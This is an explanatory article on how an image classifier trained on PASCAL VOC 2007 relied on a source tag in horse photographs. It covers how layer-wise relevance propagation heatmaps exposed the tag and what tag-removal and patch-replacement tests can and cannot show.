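# Image classifiers that relied on source tags and watermarks: how relevance heatmaps exposed them and what removal tests showed

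## The tagged horse photographs and the question they raise

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "boat". In the mid-2010s researchers found that one classifier recognised many horses by a source tag, a line of small print in the corner of the photograph that gave its source. The classifier had learned its categories from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that computer vision groups used for years to compare their methods. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) divided the classifier's score for a picture among the pixels and displayed the shares as a heatmap. For one horse photograph, almost all of the horse score lay on the source tag in the bottom left corner.

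Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, went back to the collection and found similar tags, at the bottom or bottom left, in about one fifth of the horse pictures. The tagged pictures all came from one horse-themed picture site, and the researchers write that the tags "appear distinctively on horse images". Nobody had reported this in almost ten years of heavy use of the collection. The researchers grant that a very attentive person might have spotted the tags, but the people who check such pictures already know what a horse is and look for the animal.

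Only one fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so a program that recognised nothing else would have missed four horses out of five, and this program did far better than that. Many of the untagged horse pictures show riding tournaments, where much of the evidence came from the wooden hurdles. In others, the horse and rider did contribute. "The classifier that recognised horses by a tag" is therefore shorthand for a program that used the tag as one of several cues.

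A little vocabulary is needed to see how this went unnoticed. A classifier learns from a training set, pictures that people have already labelled, and its makers then measure it on a test set, labelled pictures that it has not met before. A cue is whatever property of the picture actually moves the score. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024)

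A model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but is irrelevant to the intended task.

The older name for such behaviour comes from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic and tapped out his answers with a hoof. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, retells how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when the person questioning and watching him knew the answer. Hans was picking up tension, relaxation and small changes of posture in the questioner. A simple control for this is to have someone who does not know the answer ask the question, and see whether the horse can still count.

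### Why the test score hid the tag

The PASCAL test set had no such control, because the tag appeared about as often in the test pictures as in the training pictures. The program could use in the test whatever it had gained from the tag in training, and the result counted as skill at recognising horses in the published score.

That score was average precision. In its basic form, it ranks all the test pictures by their horse score, highest first. For each picture that really shows a horse, it takes the fraction of pictures up to and including that one that show horses, then averages these fractions. If a list of three pictures runs horse, car, horse, the fractions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 83%. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because most of the pictures contain no horse, so a program that always answered "no" would score highly.

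Average precision depends only on the order of the list, so a horse picture that rises because of the animal's shape counts as much as one that rises because of a line of text. A mark that appears almost only on horse pictures is an ideal cue by this measure, since it moves horses up the list and rarely moves anything else up.

The 2016 team compared two programs on the same test pictures. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises statistics of small image patches, and this was the program with the tag habit. The other was a deep neural network. Their scores for the six animal classes, in percent, were these:

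| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 | 21.18 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 | 13.50 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.89 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

(The caption in the 2016 paper gives the Fisher mean as 55.99, which must be a misprint: the twenty class values average 59.99, the figure that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave in 2019. The network's class values average 71.76 by the same arithmetic, slightly below the printed 72.12.)

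In hindsight, the Fisher vector classifier's result on horses looks odd, because it nearly matched the other program there but trailed it by 13 to 35 points on every other animal. A weaker program doing well on one class doesn't usually prompt an investigation, though. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried a method that compares models' scores class by class. It identified birds, dogs and sheep as the classes where the two programs differed, but not horses, where their scores were close.

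The two classifiers differ in both design and training data, which limits the comparison. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the 2007 photographs. The network first learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, and was then fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The researchers attribute much of the network's focus on the animals to its ImageNet training, which is plausible. But the table cannot show whether a network trained only on the 2007 photographs would have ignored the tag.

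Someone who already knows about the tag can find its effect in the test results. The 2019 team split the horse test pictures into those with and without a tag, then measured each program's recall, the share of horses it found, on both groups. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on the tagged pictures, while the network's hardly changed.

Even this split can mislead. In the same experiment, both classifiers seemed to do better on pictures with hurdles, but the heatmaps showed that the network was relying on the riders' knees and on the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump. The hurdles just appeared alongside that pose. Tagged pictures could also have other features in common, such as a style or a kind of subject, since they all come from one site. To isolate the tag's effect, somebody has to change only the tag and leave the rest of the picture alone. When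 the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse.

According to the 2016 paper, the same classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. Boats mostly float on water, so that cue would still work for many photographs outside the collection, though it would fail for a boat in dry dock. The tag, however, was linked to horses only because of where the collection's makers got their pictures. The 2024 survey calls the first kind of correlation world-induced and the second sampling-induced. Its example of the second is a photographer's signature that appears on pictures of waterbirds and never on pictures of landbirds.

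As the survey also points out, whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the task. The tag would be the right cue for a program that had to sort photographs by website. The classifier was trained on pictures and labels, which did not specify whether its task was to recognize horses or to identify the source. Classifiers tend to rely on a cue that is easy to learn and varies little from picture to picture rather than one that varies a great deal, as living horses do.

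### Three readings of the corner

All of this establishes that something in the corner raised the horse score. It is a further question what that something was.

A person can read the notice in the corner of the photograph, but the classifier was trained on pixel values and a yes-or-no label for "horse". No label told it which pictures carried a source tag. The researchers chose that term, and they also use "copyright tag" and "copyright watermark". These are reasonable names for the object in the photograph, but they go further than the evidence as names for the cue the classifier used, because they imply how it would respond to tags that were not in its training pictures.

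There are at least three things the program could have learned, and each can be tested.

If the mark reading is right, the classifier responds to source tags in general, whatever they look like. The horse score would then stay high even if the tag's letters, typeface, size and corner all changed.

The classifier may be responding to a local arrangement of edges that this one site's lettering happens to produce. If so, a notice in a different typeface might not affect the horse score, while a stretch of fence with similar fine edges might raise it considerably.

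If the placed-pattern reading is right, those edges raise the score only at the bottom left of the frame. The same lettering in the opposite corner would have little effect.

The training pictures fit all three readings equally well, because the tags came from one site and sat at the bottom of the picture, so the notice, its edges and its position always appeared together. Only altered pictures can distinguish the readings. The table gives the horse score that each reading predicts when somebody alters the tag in a picture that the classifier had recognised by its tag.

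| Change to the tag | Mark reading | Pattern reading | Placed-pattern reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Moved to the top right | Holds | Holds | Falls |
| Rewritten in other letters, same place and size | Holds | Falls as far as the new strokes differ | Falls as far as the new strokes differ |
| Scrambled: cut into small tiles and shuffled on the spot | Falls | Holds if the tiles keep the strokes whole | Holds if the tiles keep the strokes whole |
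| Resized, same corner | Holds while the notice is still recognisable | Falls once the strokes leave the sizes met in training | Falls once the strokes leave the sizes met in training |
| Replaced by another site's tag, same corner | Holds | Falls unless the lettering is similar | Falls unless the lettering is similar |

Removing the tag is the most obvious experiment, but it is the only row in the table where all three readings predict the same result. It can therefore show that the tag mattered, but not why. Pasting the same tag into the same corner of a car photograph, which the 2019 team also did, has the same limitation, because every reading predicts that the horse score will rise.

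Moving the tag is the only change in the table that tests whether the program responds to the tag's pattern anywhere in the image or only in a particular place. Scrambling the tag is the most telling test of whether the program recognizes it as a source tag, because scrambling makes the text unreadable to people but leaves most of the fine edges where they were. If the score stayed about the same after scrambling, it would be hard to argue that the program had learned what a source tag is.

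A real classifier could fall between these extremes. For example, if edges count everywhere but count more at the bottom left, the score might drop by a third when the tag moves. A Fisher vector classifier pools patch statistics over large regions of the picture, which gives some reason to expect a pattern tied to location, but that expectation would still need to be tested by moving the tag.

The readings also imply different failures outside the benchmark and different repairs. If the mark reading is right, the classifier is liable to label photographs from any agency that prints its name on its pictures as horses, and the repair is to find and remove every notice. If the pattern reading is right, some of the images wrongly labeled as horses will have no writing on them, and a search for watermarks will miss them. A placed pattern is the easiest to deal with, since cropping a strip off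 the bottom of each photograph would remove the cue even if nobody knew what it was.

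## How a Fisher vector classifier turns a corner tag into evidence for a horse

The Fisher vector classifier reduces a photograph to a long list of averages over small patches. The horse score is a weighted sum of those averages, with learned weights, plus a constant. No step locates a horse or a tag. But several steps that researchers added because they raised benchmark scores also happen to favour a small mark that appears in the same corner of many photographs.

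### From the photograph to 41,216 numbers

Lapuschkin and colleagues built their classifier with the public toolkit that Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues (2011) had used in *The devil is in the details* to compare five methods of summarising patches. The program first scales the picture, keeping its proportions, so that neither side is longer than 480 pixels, and converts it to greyscale.

It then covers the picture with overlapping square patches and computes a SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) descriptor for each one. SIFT, a standard way to summarize the edges in a patch, divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and records how much edge each cell contains in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. The cells are 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels wide, so the patches are 16, 24, 32 or 40 pixels wide.

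The two descriptions of the program give different spacings between patches. The 2019 paper gives steps of 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels for the four patch sizes, while the toolkit's best run used a step of 3 pixels. The average PASCAL test picture yielded about 69,000 patches, and only the 3-pixel step can produce that many.

Principal component analysis shortens each patch's descriptor from 128 numbers to 80 by keeping the combinations of those numbers that vary most, so each patch becomes a point in an 80-dimensional space.

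The next ingredient is a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes a cloud of points as a set of overlapping blobs. The program fits 256 of these blobs to patches from the training pictures, without using the labels. Blob number $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a width $\sigma_k$ in each of the 80 dimensions, and a weight $\pi_k$, the share of all patches that belong to it. For a patch $l$, the model also gives $\gamma_k(l)$, the probability that the patch belongs to blob $k$. The program then computes three kinds of number for every patch and every blob:

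$$\Psi_{\pi_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\bigl(\gamma_k(l)-\pi_k\bigr)$$

$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\gamma_k(l)\,\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

$$\Psi_{\sigma_k}(l)=\frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{2\,\pi_k}}\left[\left(\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^{2}-1\right]$$

The top line measures whether the patch belongs to the blob more than patches usually do. The middle line measures how far the patch lies from the blob's centre, and in which direction. The bottom line measures whether it lies further out or closer in than is typical. The top line gives one number per blob and the other two give 80 each, so the total is (1 + 2 · 80) · 256 = 41,216. The program averages these numbers over all the patches, and the result is the Fisher vector. (Chatfield and colleagues leave out the top line, which makes 40,960.)

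Each of these formulas averages to about zero over the patches used to fit the blobs, because the fitting procedure settles where that is true. A Fisher vector therefore records how a picture differs from the average of the whole collection, and whatever is typical of the collection cancels out. The formulas also divide by $\sqrt{\pi_k}$, which gives rare kinds of patch more influence. The factor is 5 for a blob that holds 4% of all patches and about 32 for one that holds 0.1%. Small printed letters like those in the tag are uncommon in photographs, so if they fall into a rare blob, each patch of lettering has a large influence on the Fisher vector.

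### Why the corner has its own numbers

The program computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas: the whole picture, three horizontal stripes and four quarters. This keeps some information about where each patch was, all of which a single average over the whole picture would discard. The program then joins the eight vectors into one vector of 8 · 41,216 = 329,728 numbers.

Suppose a picture is 480 by 360 pixels and has a tag 144 pixels wide and 12 pixels high in its lower left corner. The tag covers 1% of the picture, or roughly 690 of its 69,000 patches. It also covers 3% of the bottom stripe and 4% of the lower left quarter. The other five areas do not contain it.

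After the averaging, the program takes the square root of each number's absolute value and keeps the original sign. For example, one number might equal 1 for every patch on the tag and average zero over all other patches.

| Area | Average | After the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Bottom stripe | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Lower left quarter | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sum over the three areas | 0.08 | 0.47 |

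Without the division into areas and the square root, the tag would have contributed 0.01. If every patch in the lower left quarter contributes 1 to a number, that number stays at 1 after the square root. A feature that fills the whole quarter therefore outweighs the tag by a factor of 5 instead of 25.

This gain depends on the rest of the area contributing almost nothing to that number. If the other patches already put it at 0.5, the tag raises the average to 0.52 and the square root from 0.707 to 0.721, a gain of 0.014 instead of 0.20. The square root therefore helps most when a mark's edges are unlike anything else nearby, as with fine lettering on a plain background.

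The program also scales vectors to a fixed length, once for each area before it takes the square roots and again for the complete list afterwards. If the patches around the tag were so typical that they cancelled out exactly, the area's vector would come from the tag alone, and after scaling it would be the same whether the tag filled 4% of the area or 1%. No real corner is that typical, but the tag's influence depends on how unusual its surroundings are as well as on its size.

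The square root and the length scaling belong to a set of modifications that raised the method's average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 47.9% to 58.3%, as Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) reported in *Improving the Fisher kernel for large scale image classification*. Giving small, unusual details more weight helps the classifier recognize a distant bird, but it also gives more weight to a line of print.

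### How the weights make the tag count towards "horse"

The linear support vector machine is the first step that uses the labels. For each of the 20 classes, it learns a separate set of weights, one for each of the 329,728 numbers. For horses, training looks for small weights that score horse pictures above other pictures by a set margin, and it tolerates some errors.

A number that is high in many horse pictures and near zero in others makes that margin easier to reach. The numbers that describe lettering in the lower left quarter fit this description, because the tag appeared there in about a fifth of the horse pictures and in hardly any others. The program has 329,728 weights and only about 5,000 training pictures, or roughly 66 weights per picture, so training can easily fit such a coincidence.

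Each area of the picture has its own weights, so training can raise the weight of letter-like edges at the lower left without changing their weight at the upper right. The heatmaps for other classes are consistent with this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the program relied on sky in the top left and top right quarters to recognise aeroplanes. It recognised boats by water at the bottom of the picture, and boats in front of the water counted against "boat", as did a person blocking the view. When the researchers tested the program on a picture of a shipwreck on land, it computed strong evidence against "boat" and classified the picture as "aeroplane".

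### What the program can and cannot register

The classifier uses edge statistics from patches 16 to 40 pixels wide and records only which of the eight areas each patch came from, which is enough to capture texture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2016 that it relied on the look of the wool to recognize sheep and ignored the animal's exact shape. A patch 40 pixels wide can contain a good deal of wool but not the outline of a sheep that fills half the picture.

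Lettering is also a texture at this scale. A 16-pixel patch over a tag 12 pixels high would contain one or two letters, and a 40-pixel patch perhaps half a dozen. The grid of cells in each patch keeps some of the strokes' left-to-right order, but averaging across patches discards any order beyond that. Rearranging the words in the notice would therefore leave the program's numbers almost unchanged, apart from the contribution of patches that span the joins between words.

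The program does not use the meaning of the words. It has no representation of letters, and it formed its 256 blobs without any information about which patches contained writing. It does not use colour either, because the picture is converted to grey before the first patch is measured, so a red tag and a blue tag of equal brightness produce the same measurements. Changing white letters on a dark ground to dark letters on a white ground would change the measurements, because it reverses the direction of every edge.

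Some changes to the tag would have a partial effect. The program averages its four patch sizes together, so if the tag were printed two and a half times larger, the 40-pixel patches would produce the descriptors that the 16-pixel patches produced from the original. The smaller patches would contain only fragments of letters. A tilted tag would produce different descriptors, because the program measures edge directions relative to the frame of the picture.

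### Why the neural network did not use the tag

The researchers compared the Fisher vector classifier with a neural network, which gave the tag almost no weight. They offer several reasonable explanations, but the comparison doesn't show which of them are correct.

The 2019 paper attributes the Fisher vector program's reliance on the tag partly to the division of the picture into areas, which it says encourages the program to concentrate on whichever block of numbers best predicts the label. It adds that this division is known to raise the accuracy of patch-based methods considerably. Without areas, though, the program would still have the numbers for the whole picture, where the tag makes up a smaller share. The areas may therefore have strengthened the reliance on the tag without being its only source.

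The researchers also blame the training data, because the 2007 collection is small and not very diverse, and some classes have few pictures. The toolkit's results offer some indirect support for blaming what the patch-based methods have in common. Chatfield and colleagues ran five of these methods with the same kind of patches, the same eight areas and the same photographs. With patches three pixels apart and the largest vocabulary they tried for each method, all five scored between 76% and 79% on horses and between 39% and 45% on dogs. The odd lead on horses is therefore not specific to Fisher vectors. It may not be due to the tag either, since hurdles and riders would also help all five methods, and they measured only accuracy.

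The researchers also credit the network's ImageNet training, but that can't be the full explanation, because the same network treated the padded borders of its input as evidence for aeroplanes.

In 2016 they made two further suggestions. One is that the network needs context less because it is more accurate, but the two programs scored almost the same on horses, so accuracy on that class cannot explain the difference in their use of context. The other is that the network learns many classes through shared layers, which favours features of natural objects over low-level ones such as copyright text. In the Fisher vector program, each class has its own weights, so it can use a feature that helps only with horses without affecting the other classes.

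The 2016 paper also compares networks that had all trained on ImageNet. The deeper GoogLeNet relied much less on context than the older network on which the PASCAL version was based, so design seems to matter even when the training pictures are the same. But the researchers note that the networks differed in more than depth, and the comparison looked at context in general and did not involve tags.

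The network also received smaller pictures than the Fisher vector program, because the researchers shrank each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side before giving it to the network. In the 2016 paper, they note that this makes sheep's wool harder to detect, and the same reasoning applies to small print. The example tag, 12 pixels high in the Fisher vector program's picture, would be about 6 pixels high in the network's, and its thin strokes would blur together.

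Cropping may have mattered even more. The network takes a 227-pixel square, and the researchers computed its heatmaps on the central square of the 256-pixel picture. This cuts off about 14 pixels on each side, or about 27 pixels at the Fisher vector program's scale. In a landscape picture, the example tag would lose about a fifth of its length at the left. In a portrait picture, the crop removes the bottom edge of the photograph and the whole tag with it, so removing the tag beforehand could not change the network's heatmap, whatever the network had learned.

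The network's training pictures also weakened the link between the tag and the horse label. The researchers cut four corner squares and a central one from each photograph, then added a mirror image of each. If a tag sits right in the lower left corner, only two of these ten squares show all of it, and one of those is mirrored. The Fisher vector classifier always received the entire tag in the same place.

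The training data may be a simpler explanation than the network's design. One in five horse pictures in the 2007 PASCAL collection had the tag, but the network's PASCAL training used the 2012 edition. If the tag was rare there, the network had little opportunity to learn it.

No one has tested these explanations by changing one condition and keeping the others fixed. Researchers could train the Fisher vector classifier without the areas, train it on pictures shrunk to 256 pixels, or train the network from scratch on the 2007 photographs, and measure how much each version's horse score depends on the tag.

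### Which readings the design allows

The Fisher vector classifier cannot respond to source tags regardless of what they look like, because it represents a tag only through the edges that its letters produce. A tag from another site could still raise the horse score if its strokes fell into the same Gaussian clusters and deviated from their centres in the same way. Many typefaces have closely spaced upright strokes, so the classifier might respond to quite a lot of small print, but it would be responding to the pattern of edges, as it might with a wire fence.

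The design allows the classifier to respond to the lettering anywhere in the picture or only in a particular place, and makes a mixture of the two more likely than either alone. Lettering anywhere affects the numbers for the whole picture, but it affects those for the bottom stripe and the lower left quarter only if it falls within them. Suppose that the three areas in the worked example had equal weights and that lettering in any other area counted for nothing. Moving the tag to the lower right would keep 0.27 of the original 0.47, or 58%, because the tag would still be in the whole picture and the bottom stripe. Moving it to the top would keep 0.10, or 21%. The real proportions depend on the weights that the program learned. The training pictures did little to separate the effects of the three areas, because the tag was always in all of them.

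## How relevance is traced back to the tag, and how far the heatmap can be trusted

The Fisher vector classifier's horse score is a sum of 329,728 terms, too many for anyone to spot a corner tag by reading through them. A heatmap divides the score among the image's pixels by working backwards through the sum. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The two teams were largely the same, and Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person.

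### Dividing one neuron's relevance

LRP starts from the output score and treats it as a stock of relevance to share out. Each layer of the classifier hands its stock down to the layer below, and the last handover reaches the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same throughout:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(k+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(k)}=\dots=\sum_p R_p$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for the picture $x$, $R_j^{(k+1)}$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in one layer, $R_i^{(k)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in the layer below, and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. The pixel counted towards the class if $R_p$ is positive and against it if $R_p$ is negative.

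Take a neuron that looks at only two pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first pixel is white and has a weight of 3, so it contributes 1 · 3 = 3. The second is mid-grey, with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 1. The neuron's total is 4. If the layers above have given this neuron a relevance of 8, the basic rule divides the 8 in proportion to the contributions, and the pixels receive 6 and 2. In general, with $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$:

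$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The outer sum is there because a pixel usually feeds many neurons and collects a share from each.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. For this neuron it would return the weights, 3 and 2, whatever the pixels' values were. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with LRP on a network that played the video game Breakout. LRP assigned relevance to the ball and, later in training, to the tunnel that the program was digging through the wall of bricks. The sensitivity maps highlighted the area around the ball, where moving the ball would have changed the decision most, but not the tunnel.

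A heatmap can conserve the score and still be wrong. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2. Dividing the score in proportion to the size of the contributions, ignoring their signs, gives 1.5 and 0.5. Keeping the signs gives 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, but only the second shows that one input counted against the class. Bach and colleagues use a similar case to show that conserving the score does not by itself make a division unique or meaningful. They define LRP as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, so someone has to choose one.

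### The epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule

Proportional sharing goes wrong when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, the neuron's total would be 0.1, and a relevance of 8 would split into 240 and −232. These still add up to 8, but they would dominate the heatmap even though the neuron barely responded.

The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the neuron's total $z_j$:

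$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With $\epsilon=1$, the extreme shares shrink to 21.8 and −21.1, but relevance is no longer conserved, because they add up to only 0.7. The stable neuron's shares also fall, from 6 and 2 to 4.8 and 1.6, so 1.6 of the original 8 disappears.

The alpha-beta rule keeps supporting and opposing contributions apart. It divides one multiple of the relevance among the positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$ and subtracts another multiple, which it divides among the negative ones $z_{ij}^-$:

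$$R_i=\alpha\sum_j s_{ij}^{+}\,R_j-\beta\sum_j s_{ij}^{-}\,R_j,\qquad s_{ij}^{\pm}=\frac{z_{ij}^{\pm}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^{\pm}}$$

Here $s_{ij}^+$ is the fraction of neuron $j$'s positive contributions that comes from input $i$, and $s_{ij}^-$ is the corresponding fraction of its negative contributions. The two multiples must satisfy $\alpha=1+\beta$.

For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. (In 2019 they wrote the same rule with a plus sign and $\beta=-1$.) The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 8 when the toy neuron has a third input that contributes −3, bringing its total down to 1.

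| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −3 | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24 | 8 | −24 | 8 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=1$ | 12 | 4 | −12 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 12 | 4 | −8 | 8 |

The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance here and never divides by a small difference, but it fixes the balance between support and opposition in advance. The third input would receive −8 even if it contributed only −0.1, because it is the only input with a negative contribution.

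### From the horse score to the pixels of the tag

The Fisher vector classifier has no neurons, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had to write its calculation as a series of layers. They then traced relevance back from the score to the numbers in the Fisher vector, then to the patches, and finally to the pixels.

The first handover is simple because the score is a weighted sum. Each number $d$ receives its own term plus an equal slice of the constant $b$, where $w_d$ is the weight, $\phi(x)_d$ is the number after the square root and the length scaling, and $D$ is the count of numbers:

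$$R_d=w_d\,\phi(x)_d+\frac{b}{D}$$

The second handover uses the epsilon rule. A patch $l$ receives a share of each number's relevance according to $m_d(l)$, its value in the patch formulas that the classifier averages:

$$R_l=\sum_d \frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'}m_d(l')+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{l'}m_d(l')\right)}\,R_d$$

Near-cancellation is normal here because the Fisher vector's numbers are close to zero for any typical picture. In the appendix to a preprint, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the plain proportional rule with two repairs, the epsilon rule and a version that ignores the signs of the patch values. The epsilon rule with $\epsilon=100$ produced the best heatmaps by the test described below, and they used it from then on, although it breaks conservation.

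The epsilon of 100 is added to a denominator that sums over all patches, about 69,000 in an average picture. A number that averages 0.01 over them sums to 690, so 690/790, or 87%, of its relevance reaches the patches. The proportion falls to 41% at an average of 0.001 and to 6% at 0.0001. The heatmap therefore mostly leaves out the numbers on which a picture is close to typical, even if thousands of them together added a good deal to the score. Fine lettering on a plain background pushes a few numbers well away from typical, so most of its relevance reaches the patches.

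The last handover spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the pixels that the patch covers:

$$R_p=\sum_{l\,:\,p\,\in\,\mathrm{area}(l)}\frac{R_l}{|\mathrm{area}(l)|}$$

The researchers divide each patch's relevance evenly among its pixels, which number 256 in a patch 16 pixels wide and 1,600 in a patch 40 pixels wide. They call this the flat rule. They accept the lower resolution because an edge histogram has no separate weight for each pixel that could guide a finer division.

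A heatmap made this way can locate relevance only to within a patch. Within each patch, a letter and the gap beside it receive the same share. A 40-pixel patch that just touches the top of the tag also assigns relevance to pixels up to 39 above it, so a tag 12 pixels high can produce a highlighted strip 51 pixels high, about a seventh of the height of a 360-pixel picture. The heatmap therefore can't show whether the classifier responded to the letters, to their contrast with the background, or to some other fine detail in that strip.

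The pixel map also combines relevance from the three areas through which the tag affects the score: the whole picture, the bottom stripe and the lower left quarter. The second step in tracing relevance back calculates these contributions separately, so anyone with the classifier could total them for each area without editing a photograph. If nearly all the corner's relevance came through the stripe and the quarter, that would support the placed-pattern reading, in which the lettering counts only at the bottom left.

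### What the horse heatmaps looked like

When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from the photograph whose relevance lay almost entirely on it, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, while the network's stayed about the same. In their more specific 2019 account, the strong heat in the corner vanished and the rest of the Fisher vector heatmap did not change. The two descriptions are consistent if the first refers to the map's overall look, which the hot corner had dominated.

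A single picture could be unrepresentative, so the researchers also averaged heatmaps over random samples of 47 to 177 pictures per class. The Fisher vector classifier's average for horses showed high relevance along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. Its average for boats showed high relevance along the bottom, where the water is. For both classes, the network's averages were highest around the middle, where photographers tend to put the subject.

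They then tried to reduce each class to one figure. PASCAL VOC comes with bounding boxes, rectangles that annotators drew tightly around each object. The outside-inside relevance ratio $\mu$ compares the average relevance of a pixel outside the boxes with that of a pixel inside them:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}$$

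In the 2019 version, $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ contain only pixels with positive relevance. A ratio of 0.40 means that such a pixel outside the box carried, on average, 40% as much relevance as one inside it. These are some of the published class averages, and the mean is calculated from all 20.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
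| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Cow | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Cat | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The ratio stood out for boats and aeroplanes but not for horses. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for horses was slightly below its average, and the gap between the two programs was smaller for horses than for cows, cats or dogs. The table therefore gave no reason to inspect the horse heatmaps first.

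About a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag. If the class average is 0.40, the tagged pictures can average at most 2.0, because no ratio can fall below zero. But a horse whose box fills 40% of the picture would have a ratio of 12.7 if 95% of the relevance lay outside the box and positive pixels were spread evenly. So the published example cannot be typical of the tagged pictures unless the box around the horse often included the corner with the tag. That could happen when a horse fills the frame, and the tag's relevance would then count as the horse's.

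The average heatmap did better than the ratio because it preserves position. A corner that is hot in one picture out of five is still visible in the average, whereas the ratio combines it with everything else outside the box. Clustering the heatmaps shows even more, because it puts the tagged pictures in groups of their own.

### The check against random ordering

Some of the Fisher vector heatmaps looked sensible, with heat on wheels for bicycles, rails for trains and tableware for dining tables. But a heatmap can highlight what a person would look for even when the classifier used something else, so the researchers also ran a test that did not depend on anyone's judgement.

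The test replaces patches in order of their heatmap ranking, starting with the highest. If the highest-ranked patches produced the score, it should fall faster than when patches are replaced at random. In the preprint, Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that they replaced patch descriptors instead of pixels because altered pixels could themselves count towards some class. A blurred region can look like sky or water, and random colours create sharp edges. They drew the substitute descriptors from the Gaussian mixture, which models what patches in the collection usually look like.

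The researchers replaced the 10,000 highest-ranked patches, about one in seven, in batches of 100, and recomputed the score after each batch. They ran this test five times for each of the 5,774 correct detections across the 20 classes, for a total of 28,870 runs. The LRP order worked better than a random one.

Beating a random ranking is evidence that the heatmaps depend on the classifier's score, but a random ranking is a weak baseline. Unusual patches move a Fisher vector more than typical ones do, so any ranking that put unusual patches first might well beat a random one. A ranking by edge strength, which doesn't require the classifier, would have been a harder comparison. The researchers also used this test to choose between versions of their rule, so the winning version was selected partly for its good result here. The runs also cover all 20 classes together, so they don't test the heatmaps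 for horses separately.

Removal tests have another weakness, which Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* If a model answers yes when either of two features is present, and a picture has both, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so that feature looks useless in the test. The horse score is closer to a sum, so removing the tag should lower it even when a hurdle remains in the picture, though the yes-or-no answer might stay the same.

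### Planting a mark and looking for it

A firmer test of heatmaps uses a classifier known to rely on a cue that the researchers planted. Planting a cue does not guarantee this, since the model may ignore it and use the original picture. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues matched the backgrounds of dog and bird photographs perfectly to the labels, assuming that a correct heatmap would then mark only the background. When Zhou and colleagues re-examined the set, a model trained on it reached high accuracy from the animals alone, from the backgrounds alone and from both together, so nobody could say which of them a correct heatmap should mark.

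Zhou and colleagues solved this by removing the link between the original picture and its label. They took pairs of easily confused bird species, with 1,200 Flickr photographs of each, and flipped each label with a probability of one half. They then altered only the pictures that ended up with the positive label, by adding a watermark, blurring a region, or changing its brightness, hue or pixel noise. A model that scores well above 50% on such data has to use the alteration.

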